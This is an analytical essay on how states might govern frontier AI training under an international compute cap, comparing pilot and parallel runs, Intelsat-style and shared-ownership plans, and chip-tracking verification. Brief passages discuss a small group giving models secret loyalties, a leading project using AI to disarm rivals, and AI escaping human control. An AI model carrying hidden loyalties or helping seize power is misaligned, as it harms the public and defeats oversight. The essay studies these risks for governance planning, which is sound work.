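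At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The newspaper also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of international trade, who thinks the US wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. A pilot under American control might fit that aim, but China would have little reason to wait for it. Under shared control, how much the US would lose by waiting would depend on the true size of its lead. If waiting shortened that lead by six months, a seven-month lead would almost disappear, while the lead of a year or more that Trump claims would shrink to no less than six months.

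## How much power would the first run give its holders?

In the five-developer example, the pilot's model is trained by month 4 and the followers' models by month 10, so the pilot's holders have the strongest model to themselves for six months. If nobody may use a follower's model before examiners clear it in month 12, the lead lasts eight months. This repeats at every step. If the next pilot starts in month 12, its holders are ahead from month 16 to month 22, so one pilot's holders or another's are ahead about half the time.

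Starting the next pilot in month 6, alongside the followers, would make the lead permanent. That pilot would finish training on the same day as the followers but with three times their compute, so the holders would always be a full step ahead. If the lead is meant to be temporary, the agreement must delay the next pilot until the followers have finished.

A parallel step gives the new level to five developers at once, three in one state and one in each of two others. If governments can tell their companies what to do, power is about as concentrated as it would be with 2.3 equal holders (one divided by the sum of the squares of the states' shares, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2), which is still less concentrated than with a single holder.

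### Weights, research, release and permission

The most basic power comes from having the model's weights, the file of trained parameters. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. This power is hard to take back, because an inspector who watches someone delete a copy can't be sure it was the only one.

Holders can also use the model for AI research, which may give them an advantage that outlasts the waiting period. Algorithmic efficiency usually doubles every nine months. Suppose the pilot's model doubles that pace for its holders between months 4 and 10. Their methods would end up 1.6 times as efficient as the followers'. If research went five times as fast, the lead would be more than sixfold, which is larger than the threefold step itself. When the followers catch up in compute in month 10, they will still lack the better methods unless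 the holders publish them.

Deployment is another source of power, because whoever controls it decides who may use the model, for what and at what price. If the temporary ban on general use suggested earlier covers only outsiders, the holders become the model's only users. The ban should therefore also cover the holders' use of the model for their own work, except for the examination.

Only a pilot gives its holders the power to decide when others may follow. Holders who benefit from their lead have a reason to prolong the examination, and a three-month extension would lengthen the lead from six months to nine. Followers would struggle to tell whether the holders' doubts were sincere. One remedy would be to lock the model away from the end of the tests until the followers have finished training, so that the holders would gain little from delay.

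How much a six-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes an extreme case in which the first AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The project that built it could then automate most of the economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up. It would in effect be a world government, even if nobody had planned that. The paper calls this scenario speculative and also considers one in which bottlenecks slow progress and competitors soon catch up. In that case, a pilot's lead would be worth some money and prestige. States would have to agree on the waiting period without knowing which case they were in.

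### One Western project or several

The closest published analysis, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), compares one permanent Western project with several. It examines how racing, power and security would change if the US merged its AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one.

They find the effect on racing unclear. One project would end the race between Western companies, but regulation could also slow that race, and competitors have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems and publish safety research. Pooling Western chips might increase the lead over China and give the US more time to pause. But China might respond by centralising too, or by trying harder to steal the model. If the US had created the project to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment would be politically difficult.

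A single project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have worse access to them. It would also be closer to the government, partly because a president can pay more attention to one project than to six. Hadshar and Davidson worry that a small group could use such a project to seize power, perhaps by giving its models secret loyalties, meaning hidden biases in favour of that group. Rules could limit the project, but they would be easier to reverse than pressure from competitors.

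A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more attractive target and might have more staff than the companies it replaced. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, though their best guess is that it would be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They expect the difference between well-designed and badly designed projects to matter more than the number of projects.

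They also suggest that any leader could be required to accept outside oversight, offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. The last rule would do little in the five-developer example, because a threefold step is already a fairly strict limit on the lead. The followers' existing models are only a factor of three behind in compute, so the gap in effective compute would reach ten only if the holders' methods also became more than three times as efficient.

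Many replies to the forum version of *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* defend centralisation. Apart from the urn argument described earlier, their main objection is about security. If thieves need to rob only one company, the technology is only as safe as the least careful company. One reader illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a thief has a 50 per cent chance of robbing a single project. With three companies, the thief has to divide the effort, so the chance might fall to 33 per cent for each, but the chance of at least one success is 70 per cent. A defender of the note replies that security only has to be good enough, and expects that the US government could protect two to five projects very well.

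With the same numbers, five developers in a parallel step would lose at least one model about 87 per cent of the time. Running a pilot first would raise the figure to 93 per cent, because it adds a target. The pilot's security advantage is that there is only one model to guard during the months when the new level is least understood.

Other replies are that one project is easier to stop than many, which the note's defenders accept, and that its researchers could investigate a warning sign before going further. A more basic objection is that the conclusion depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. If that is likely, it matters less who is in charge and more how careful they are. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many of their readers would put it. One of the two later became more worried about racing and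 wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Their case against centralising applies only partly to a pilot. They compare one project with several companies under one government, while a pilot under international supervision might have several governments behind it. The five developers would also survive, keeping their staff and their models at the old level, so experts outside the pilot could still recognise a hidden loyalty or a misleading test report if they were allowed to examine the pilot's model. But the developers' right to follow is only a rule, and nothing in the design would force the pilot's holders to honour it if they became powerful enough during the wait.

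### A project modelled on Intelsat

One way to reduce this danger is to give several governments a say. Intelsat was a treaty organisation that built a global satellite network. Its member states owned shares and voted largely in proportion to their investment. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" on similar lines and includes a draft treaty. The proposal is explicitly a work in progress, and its author expects some details to be wrong, but few other plans are specific enough to test.

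The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is left out to make it easier for China to join later. Other states and large companies could buy in. Members would agree not to train models above 1e27 FLOP without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies to train models three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise build.

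The US would own 52 per cent of the project and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing, which includes non-members that stay below the threshold and don't attack members. Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally among these countries and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be sold in stages, but companies that buy shares would get no votes. Non-members in good standing would also get cheap, restricted access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Everyone else would be cut off from trade in AI.

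Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the principles it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the computing would be in the US and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the nine founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Members would replace this arrangement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

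### Would these safeguards hold against the host?

The voting rules limit US power less than they appear to. The US has 52 per cent of the votes only if countries own all the other shares. Until someone buys some of the 23 per cent for sale, the US holds 52 of the 77 percentage points already allocated, or 67.5 per cent of the votes. Its share would be the same if companies bought the full 23 per cent, because their shares carry no votes. In either case, the US would have a two-thirds majority by itself unless the treaty counts unsold and non-voting shares in the total.

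The founders' separate vote would then be the only real check. Four of the other eight founders could use it to block a major decision, however few shares they owned. The plan's summary includes this vote, but the draft treaty leaves it out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. As drafted, the treaty could therefore let the US make even major decisions alone.

The list of major decisions also omits approving another developer's run above 1e27 FLOP and changing the threshold. Both would presumably need only a simple majority, so the US could decide when anyone else may follow. A pilot's followers would want to share that power most. A treaty for a pilot could fix this by adding the opening of a new level to the list.

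Votes matter only while the host respects them. The kill switches are meant for cases where it doesn't, such as the US seizing the data centres after the project had built AGI. A switch that relies on a stop signal is a poor defence, because a host with soldiers in the building can cut the cable. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a better version. Several countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending signed messages, so cutting the cable would stop the computers.

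In an agreement among three states, the computers could be set to run only with messages from any two of them. A single nervous or hostile government could not then stop the pilot, and no state could run it alone. Engineers with months of undisturbed access to the hardware could probably remove this lock or move the weights to other chips, so the lock would mainly give the other states time to respond.

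Dividing the weights protects them while nobody is using them. But the computers need the complete model during training and testing, so the host of the data centre has its best chance to copy it in those months. Chips that keep data encrypted while they work would make copying harder, though few governments would trust them completely against a state that owns the building. Dividing the weights is most useful after the examination, when the holders no longer need the model. Locking the model this way could remove their reason to delay the followers.

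Placing half of the computing abroad would not prevent a seizure either. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the American half would be more than enough to run it. The other founders could still threaten to restrict the supply of chips and chip-making machines. That threat is serious for a host that wants to keep building larger models for years, but weak for one that expects to win within six months.

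Equity gives non-members income and a reason to stay below the threshold, but hardly any control, and the host could cancel the payments on the day it took over. These measures would make a seizure slower, harder and more obvious. They would probably deter a government that still needed its allies, but none would stop one that believed the model had made allies unnecessary.

### Narrower tasks or wider ownership

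A comment under the forum version of Hadshar and Davidson's note proposes instead to limit what the project may do. A "Pre-Training Project" would be the only body allowed to increase the effective compute used in pre-training. It would also check its models for catastrophic risks and do the post-training needed for these two tasks, but it could do nothing else. More than five companies would adapt the models, turn them into products, sell access and test them for particular uses.

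This removes most of the power over deployment. The project could not charge monopoly prices, build up profits for political lobbying or use its models to shape public opinion. But it would keep the original weights and decide when to train a larger model. It would also keep much of its research advantage, because the comment explicitly allows post-training that turns models into AI research agents. The project would still have to license all the companies on equal terms, since otherwise it could reward its friends. The comment says more work is needed to see whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

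The companies would adapt the project's model instead of training their own, so they would not be followers in the sense used here. That would save the 1.5e28 FLOP that the five followers' runs use in the example. It would also leave everyone with the same base model and any hidden flaw in it.

A pilot could adopt the ban and make it stricter by forbidding AI research that the examination does not need. This would also block safety research that only the new model could do, so states might make an exception for that research if the project published the results. In the example, the pilot's 225,000 to 300,000 chips would have no authorised work after month 6, and the holders would be tempted to find other uses for them. The project could reduce that temptation and recover part of the cost by renting the chips to the followers.

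Bostrom would leave development to one or more AGI companies, which would sell shares to investors worldwide, including governments and citizens of rival states. The host government would regulate safety as usual but promise not to nationalise the companies or force foreign shareholders out. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any new treaty body, and that rich and powerful shareholders would resist a seizure. The model also needs little public money and is close to what already exists.

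Bostrom contrasts this with a nationalised American project, which would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership. On the Gini index, where 1 means that one person owns everything, he puts such a project at about 0.96, even if all Americans had equal stakes. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. The difference is modest, and share ownership is a better measure of who profits than of who decides. He gives an example with three classes of shares, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1 per cent of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the lowest, the top class would hold 91 per cent of the votes. He says that profits and votes should ideally both be spread widely, but the model doesn't guarantee this.

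The larger doubt is whether the host would keep its promise. Bostrom admits that an AGI company might be more exposed to seizure than a defence contractor, because it would be richer and employ fewer people for its size. Forethought expects that a government would step in anyway, in haste and without its allies, and adds that company boards were not designed to exercise political power. To guard against seizure, Bostrom proposes dispersing data centres, using legal protections against expropriation and giving foreign states the shared keys described above. Some of these safeguards are also part of the Intelsat plan.

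The table shows who would hold each power under the three plans and in a parallel step.

| Power | Intelsat plan | Pre-Training Project | Open global investment, one company | Parallel step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | Nine founders, in parts | The project and its licensees | The company | Five developers |
| Using the model for AI research | The project, which the US can direct | Mainly the project | The company, under the host's rules | Five developers |
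| Deciding on release | Two-thirds of votes and of founders | More than five companies | The company, unless the host objects | Each developer, once cleared |
| Letting others train at the level | A simple majority, so the US | Nobody | The host government, if it licenses others | Not needed |

Bostrom's model would suit a pilot badly if private investors had to pay for it, because they would expect a return and a pilot that is not allowed to sell its AI model could not provide one. If the company could sell the AI model, its shareholders would gain from every month the followers had to wait. With several companies, Bostrom's model is much closer to a parallel step, and wide shareholding could then spread some of the profits beyond the three states that have developers.

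### Smallpox in Atlanta and Siberia

States could also avoid a single holder by supervising two sites, as they have done with smallpox. After vaccination ended the disease in nature, the remaining danger was the virus in laboratories. In 1978, a photographer at a medical school in Birmingham, England, caught it there and died. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* reports that 75 laboratories stored the virus in 1975. By 1984 only two did, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* reports that the World Health Assembly, where World Health Organization (WHO) member states meet, had called for destroying all stocks except those at one American and one Soviet centre. The Russian stock is now at VECTOR, a laboratory in Siberia.

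WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee that has overseen all research with the live virus since 1999. A 2007 resolution requires inspections of both sites every two years and asks for public reports, according to WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections*. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 inspections between 2009 and spring 2026, eight in Atlanta and seven at VECTOR. Inspections have fallen behind schedule, most seriously at VECTOR, which nobody inspected between February 2019 and October 2023. But WHO teams have inspected VECTOR twice since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, most recently in November 2025, so inspections of both sites have continued despite a severe breakdown in relations between the two host countries.

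The inspectors have little formal power. After the 2026 visit to Atlanta, WHO (2026) reported nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan for further improvements. After an earlier visit, WHO (2017) stated that the CDC, which had 30 days to send such a plan, remained responsible for the virus. Neither report suggests that WHO could take the virus away.

The limits of this oversight became clear when other states wanted the stocks destroyed. *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory* recounts that a WHO committee recommended destruction in 1994 and that the Assembly agreed in 1996, setting a 1999 deadline. That deadline passed, the US and Russia resisted further ones, and both still have the virus. One scientific argument for keeping it, made by Weinstein (2011) in *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?*, is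 that researchers still had much to learn from it about the human immune system. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* counters that scientists had largely completed the approved research and that the two stocks could give hostile states an excuse to develop biological weapons of their own.

Parity meant that neither superpower had a monopoly on the authorised stocks, which probably made it easier for both to accept cutting the number of laboratories holding them from 75 to two. It did not give other states control over either host. It may even have made the stocks harder to destroy, since each holder could cite the other's stock as a reason to keep its own.

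AI would put more strain on such an arrangement because a model may help its holders build the next one, which a frozen virus can't do. Copies of a model are also easier to make and hide than vials. Even vials can escape notice, as in 2014, when staff found forgotten smallpox samples, probably from the 1950s, in a US government storage room outside the two authorised sites.

If an American and a Chinese pilot started on the same day, neither state would have the strongest model alone. In the earlier model of shared hazards, a second pilot raises the risk of disaster only from 3.6 to 4.0 per cent, which may be acceptable if it avoids a single holder. But if both hosts enjoyed their lead, they might agree to prolong the followers' wait, and the developer in the third state could do no more about it than the states that wanted the smallpox stocks destroyed. The decision to let followers start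 should therefore lie with a body in which the two hosts together cannot outvote everyone else.

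## Which arrangement is fairer to states?

Only a few states have enough chips to take advantage of a parallel step. A pilot run can give the other states a say and lower the risk they bear, but it makes the leading states wait to do something they already could. Whether that is fair depends on what a state is entitled to expect, and people can mean different things by a fair agreement.

### The same rule, an equal say or a fair share

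Some people consider an agreement fair if it applies the same rule to every state, with one cap and one starting date, and names no country. Others want states to have an equal say in when the cap rises, who tests the models and whether a model has passed. Still others judge fairness by whether each state gets a fair share of the benefits and bears a fair share of the danger. An agreement can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

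Suppose that in the five-developer example, the first state's three developers lead and the other two states' developers lag behind. A fourth state has signed the agreement but has no developer.

A parallel step meets the first standard completely. A pilot also meets it if international staff run the pilot and all five developers may follow on the same day. A pilot fails the standard if one state's company runs it and keeps the model, because the agreement then gives that state a right the others lack.

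An equal say depends on how states count votes. With one vote each, the leading state has a quarter of the votes. If votes were proportional to the number of developers, it would have 60 per cent and the fourth state would have none. States could vote on raising the cap under either arrangement. But in a parallel step, companies decide everything between the cap's rise and the examination, including which data to use and which precautions to take. With a pilot, states can make those decisions together, at least for the first run.

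An accident could harm people everywhere, including in the fourth state. With the values used earlier, a pilot cuts the risk of disaster by almost half, so the fourth state gains from a pilot even if it has no vote and never sees the model. Its main loss is having to wait six months longer to buy the services of the followers' models.

### Who has the chips

The United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an AI governance group at the University of Oxford. The American figure comes from Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*, which describes clusters of chips as of May 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same American and Chinese figures, but as shares of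 its own dataset of 500 machines.

The dataset covers only a small part of the world's chips. In the blueprint's chart for October 2025, clusters in the US, China and the rest of the G7 add up to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures chips by their performance relative to Nvidia's H100. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million. "Controls" is also a stronger word than the data support, because Epoch AI counted chips by location, and American companies own data centres abroad.

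Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, based on customs records and production data instead of a list of known clusters. In October 2026, it reported that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be growing. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent of each year's new compute from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026.

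China's total is harder to estimate because some of its chips are smuggled and Chinese users reach others remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts both and estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a stated margin of error of a factor of ten. Most countries have nothing comparable. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, cites Oxford research that found data centres for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

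A run of 1e27 FLOP takes at least 200,000 H100s by the estimate cited earlier, so a run of 3e27 in the same time would take 600,000. If the US has 72 per cent of Stanford's world total, it has enough chips for about twenty such runs at once, and China might have enough for four. The known clusters in the other six G7 countries added up to 79,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025. These comparisons are crude because most of the chips are already being used to serve customers and the list of clusters is incomplete. But they show that under a common cap on the size of a run, companies in some states could still do many more runs than companies in others.

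### What each kind of state would get

The table applies the three standards to the four states in the example.

| Standard | Leading developers | Lagging developers | No developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rule | Can use a parallel step at once | May lack the chips for a parallel step, and a pilot gives them time | Has a right it cannot use either way |
| An equal say | Gives up some control in a pilot | Gains influence over the first run | Gains influence over the first run, if it has a vote |
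| A fair share | Gets most of the benefits of a parallel step | Gains from a pilot if it shares its findings | Bears less risk with a pilot, but needs a promise of benefits |

The leading state has a reasonable complaint. Its companies paid for their chips and data centres, and a pilot stops them from using this equipment at the new level for six months because other states are behind or worried. The companies can still train at the old level and sell their existing models, so they lose only part of the value. The pilot also lowers the risk to the leading state's own citizens.

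The complaint is stronger about profits than about danger, because a company that pays for its chips has a good claim to what they earn but a much weaker claim to expose people in other countries to a risk of accident they never agreed to. If the hazards at the new level are small or come mainly from individual developers' mistakes, a pilot does little to protect those people, and the leading state is right to object.

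### A laboratory for the countries in between

Abecassis and colleagues write for countries they call "bridge powers", which have researchers, data and computers but not on the scale needed to stay at the frontier alone. They think a bridge power that uses American or Chinese models becomes dependent on a supplier who may copy its data, raise prices or cut off access, while one that limits its use of these models falls behind economically and militarily. They propose that bridge powers build frontier models together.

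The economic argument is that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people will use it, so ten countries that share one model pay for it once. Abecassis and colleagues project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the largest cluster will cost $20.6 billion. The EU plans to have five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If their chips are as good as those that trained GPT-6 Astra, three of these sites working as one could complete the example's run of 3e27 FLOP in four months.

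Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff. They might all receive the same licences to the models, or licences in proportion to their contributions, and the laboratory would regularly share its research findings with them. Abecassis and colleagues expect that members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from others, whereas a single state faces few such obstacles.

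Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The memo reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, but this includes people who have built their careers in American companies and may not want to leave. The plan also depends on chips designed in the US, which the memo acknowledges in a footnote. The memo calls a partnership the "only viable path" to frontier models at a manageable cost without a loss of sovereignty, but this claim rests largely on its authors' own ratings of four strategies.

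In a parallel step, this laboratory would be a sixth licensed developer. The common rule would then be worth more, because a group of states could together use a right that none could use alone. The laboratory could also host a pilot, but the US and China would then have to wait for a project that includes neither of them and has never trained a frontier model. The US would probably refuse. States with little to contribute, such as those with no chips or researchers, would gain least from the plan because they are not bridge powers.

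### Seven European countries

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a smaller project in Paris on 2 December 2026, with support from the European Commission. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* calls the project the European Future AI Initiative. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* calls the project's laboratory the European Future AI Lab and describes it as part of an effort to rely less on American and Chinese providers.

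The motive is similar to that of the Oxford memo. In September, France and the Netherlands called for European action on both developing frontier models and getting access to them, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch Tech Dialogue* (2026). HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA* reports that Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the Paris summit that the US and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, also sees membership as a way to take part in discussions about the future of European AI, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. For a country without a leading developer, taking part in these discussions may matter as much as the models.

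The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion, but not all of this is cash. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. One of them is the American chipmaker AMD, which shows how hard it is to avoid American suppliers. A consortium of states would own the non-profit laboratory, which would hire researchers and choose projects. It is due to start work in the second quarter of 2027. Libnanews points out that the founders have not yet settled the licences for its results and models, so it is unclear how much outsiders could reuse.

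The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million chip-hours a year for five years, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night. By the published estimates, Astra's training took 216 to 288 million chip-hours, and a run of 3e27 FLOP on the same chips would take roughly 650 to 860 million. The full five-year European contribution of 500 million chip-hours would not be enough for one such run.

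The laboratory can be useful without matching Astra. It plans to work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for scientific research. But it would not make its seven members leading states, and it would need far more computing power to train at the new level in a parallel step.

### What China asks for

China's official statements use the language of all three standards. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 states that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for more representation and a stronger voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on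 AI and warned against letting the technology become exclusive to a few countries and companies.

Many governments share part of this view. Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress* reports that about a hundred countries, including China, France and India, signed a statement in February 2025 calling for a global dialogue and for avoiding market concentration so that more people could use AI. The US and the UK did not sign it.

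Under its stated principles, China should reject an exclusive project it does not belong to. A parallel step would give China formally equal rights, but if the US kept its limits on chip exports, China could object that the US was withholding the chips Chinese developers need to use those rights. A pilot would fit the Chinese position if Chinese staff took part and Chinese developers had a firm right to follow. A pilot under American control would look like the exclusive group that the initiative opposes.

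China also has its own interests. It is the second-largest holder of compute, so a rule against monopoly mainly disadvantages the US. The Chinese documents do not say whether China would wait for a pilot hosted elsewhere, or whether it would let other states share control of one on its own territory.

### The two classes of the nuclear treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, shows what can happen to states that accept a lower rank in return for promises. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which only five countries had done. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, however much their circumstances change.

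In return, Article IV confirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and requires members that can help others develop it to do so. Article VI requires members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament but sets no deadline. More than half a century later, the same five states still have their weapons. Exporting states have also narrowed the help promised in Article IV by restricting sales of sensitive equipment, partly because India used a reactor supplied for peaceful purposes to make material for its 1974 nuclear test.

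Article V made an even more specific promise. Some engineers then hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions, and the treaty was to give non-nuclear states the benefits at a low price that excluded research costs. The technology never became practical, and the service was never offered. A promise to share a pilot's future medical discoveries could fail in the same way, even if everyone who made it was sincere.

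The states without nuclear weapons had one strong source of leverage, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty initially ran for only 25 years. They lost it in 1995, when the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. Followers in a compute agreement should keep their leverage. Their right to train could begin automatically once a jointly chosen panel approved the pilot's model, and the agreement could lapse if the panel gave no decision within a fixed time.

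The NPT had advantages even for its weaker members. Nearly every country joined, and many feared a nuclear-armed neighbour more than they resented the privileges of the five recognised nuclear states. States without AI developers could accept a pilot for a similar reason. But India has never joined and has long objected to the treaty's division of states into two classes. A state with a strong AI industry could object in the same way to an agreement that permanently made it a follower.

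Belfield proposes an "NPT for AI" that offers a more immediate reward. States could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified their regulation of frontier models. The agency would also promote research and share benefits. Any state could qualify by changing its laws, so a state's class would not depend on whether it was ahead on a particular date. But the countries that make the chips would still decide whether to honour a certificate, and a state with no chips to withhold could do little if they refused.

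### What could make waiting fair

The most obvious compensation is access to the pilot's model, but the temporary ban on general use suggested earlier would rule this out during the wait. Limited access might still work, with supervisors running approved medical or scientific tasks for member states on the pilot's computers. Cheap general access could follow in month 12. By then the followers' models would be available too, so this access would be worth little to the leading state but quite a lot to a state with no developer.

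Sharing the pilot's findings costs less than offering places on its staff, and the findings can arrive sooner. Followers could use a report on the pilot's hazards immediately, but a state without specialists might hardly understand it. Staff places are probably more valuable to that state, since its engineers and examiners would bring their experience home. These places also increase the risk of theft, so it would be safer to put most newcomers on the examination team, which needs to test the model but not to hold a copy of its weights.

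States could also take turns as hosts. If a pilot takes place each year and each step triples the cap, the first three pilots would use 3e27, 9e27 and 2.7e28 FLOP. The last of three hosts would get the most powerful model of the round, but only if the agreement survived two more years. That host would also need a data centre many times larger than the first host's, unless chips improved greatly. The states could draw lots to decide the hosting order. Without chips, the fourth state could not host a pilot, but it could host the examining body.

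The Intelsat plan offers equity to countries in good standing, but that equity would pay nothing while nobody is allowed to sell the pilot's model. A small levy on the followers' sales would be a more reliable source of money, since the followers profit from the pilot's warnings. The states could give part of the proceeds to members with no developer of their own.

### What members of ITER pay and receive

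ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, shows how rivals can share an expensive machine. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the US. The EU, as host, pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost, and the other six pay about 9 per cent each. Members deliver most of their contributions as components from their own factories, which keeps much of the money in their own economies. Each member has access to all the project's scientific results and to the intellectual property it creates.

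With the same shares, the host of a pilot costing $1.5 billion to $3 billion would pay roughly $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, and each of six other members would pay about $140 million to $270 million. The host would pay five times as much as each other member because it also gets the jobs, the data centre and the closest contact with the model. Equal access to the results would be harder to copy, because a pilot's training methods might help a member build a dangerous machine within a few months, whereas a fusion reactor's results do not.

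ITER also shows how late a joint project can run. When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the reactor to start within about ten years. A later schedule aimed for 2025. In 2024 the project presented a new schedule, which has research operations beginning in 2034 and the main fusion experiments in 2039, and adds about €5 billion to the cost. Producing unique components in many countries contributed to the delays, because faulty parts had to be repaired before assembly could continue. Abecassis and colleagues, who cite ITER as a precedent, concede that an AI project would have to be much faster.

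The European laboratory may have started about eight months late. *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that a European Frontier AI initiative led by France, Germany and the Commission was due to launch in late March 2026. This may have been an earlier form of the project launched in December.

Delay would be more unfair in a pilot than in ITER, because ITER's members may build other reactors while they wait. If a pilot started eight months late, the followers' six-month wait would become fourteen months, unless the agreement counted the wait from a fixed date. Renting an existing data centre would avoid most construction delays. The agreement could also set a deadline for the host to start, and pass the turn to the next host if the first misses it. This rule should not apply to a pilot whose model fails its examination, since the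 followers would then be waiting because of a danger the pilot was meant to find.

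## Which arrangement is easier to verify?

A pilot makes the inspectors' work easier for six months but adds to it over the whole step. While the pilot trains, inspectors supervise only one run at the new level, and any other run above the old cap is a violation whatever its purpose. They then supervise the followers' five runs, for a total of six instead of the five under parallel steps. Inspectors search for secret runs throughout the step under both arrangements.

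Inspectors have to find large runs that nobody has declared, measure the runs that developers have declared, and confirm that developers carried out the required tests and safeguards. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work in a similar way and point out that a cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of cheating in known data centres but only half of it in hidden ones, a state that wanted to cheat would build a hidden one, and raising the detection rate in known data centres to 99 per cent would make no difference.

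### Finding undeclared runs

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret buildings. States would first declare the chips they have. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. A register would track each new chip from the factory to its data centre. This is feasible because few companies are involved in making the chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced machines for printing chips.

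Inspectors could start visiting sites and counting chips now if states let them in. Checking chips' locations remotely is less reliable. A chip can exchange signals with servers in known places, and a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and anyone who extracts the key can fake the chip's location.

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, which covers more than 100,000 chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the US to install it and also plans physical checks. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a US House of Representatives committee passed a bill in 2026 that would make location tracking compulsory for exported chips. Both measures serve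 American export controls, and China would be very unlikely to accept a register kept by an American company as proof of what American developers are doing.

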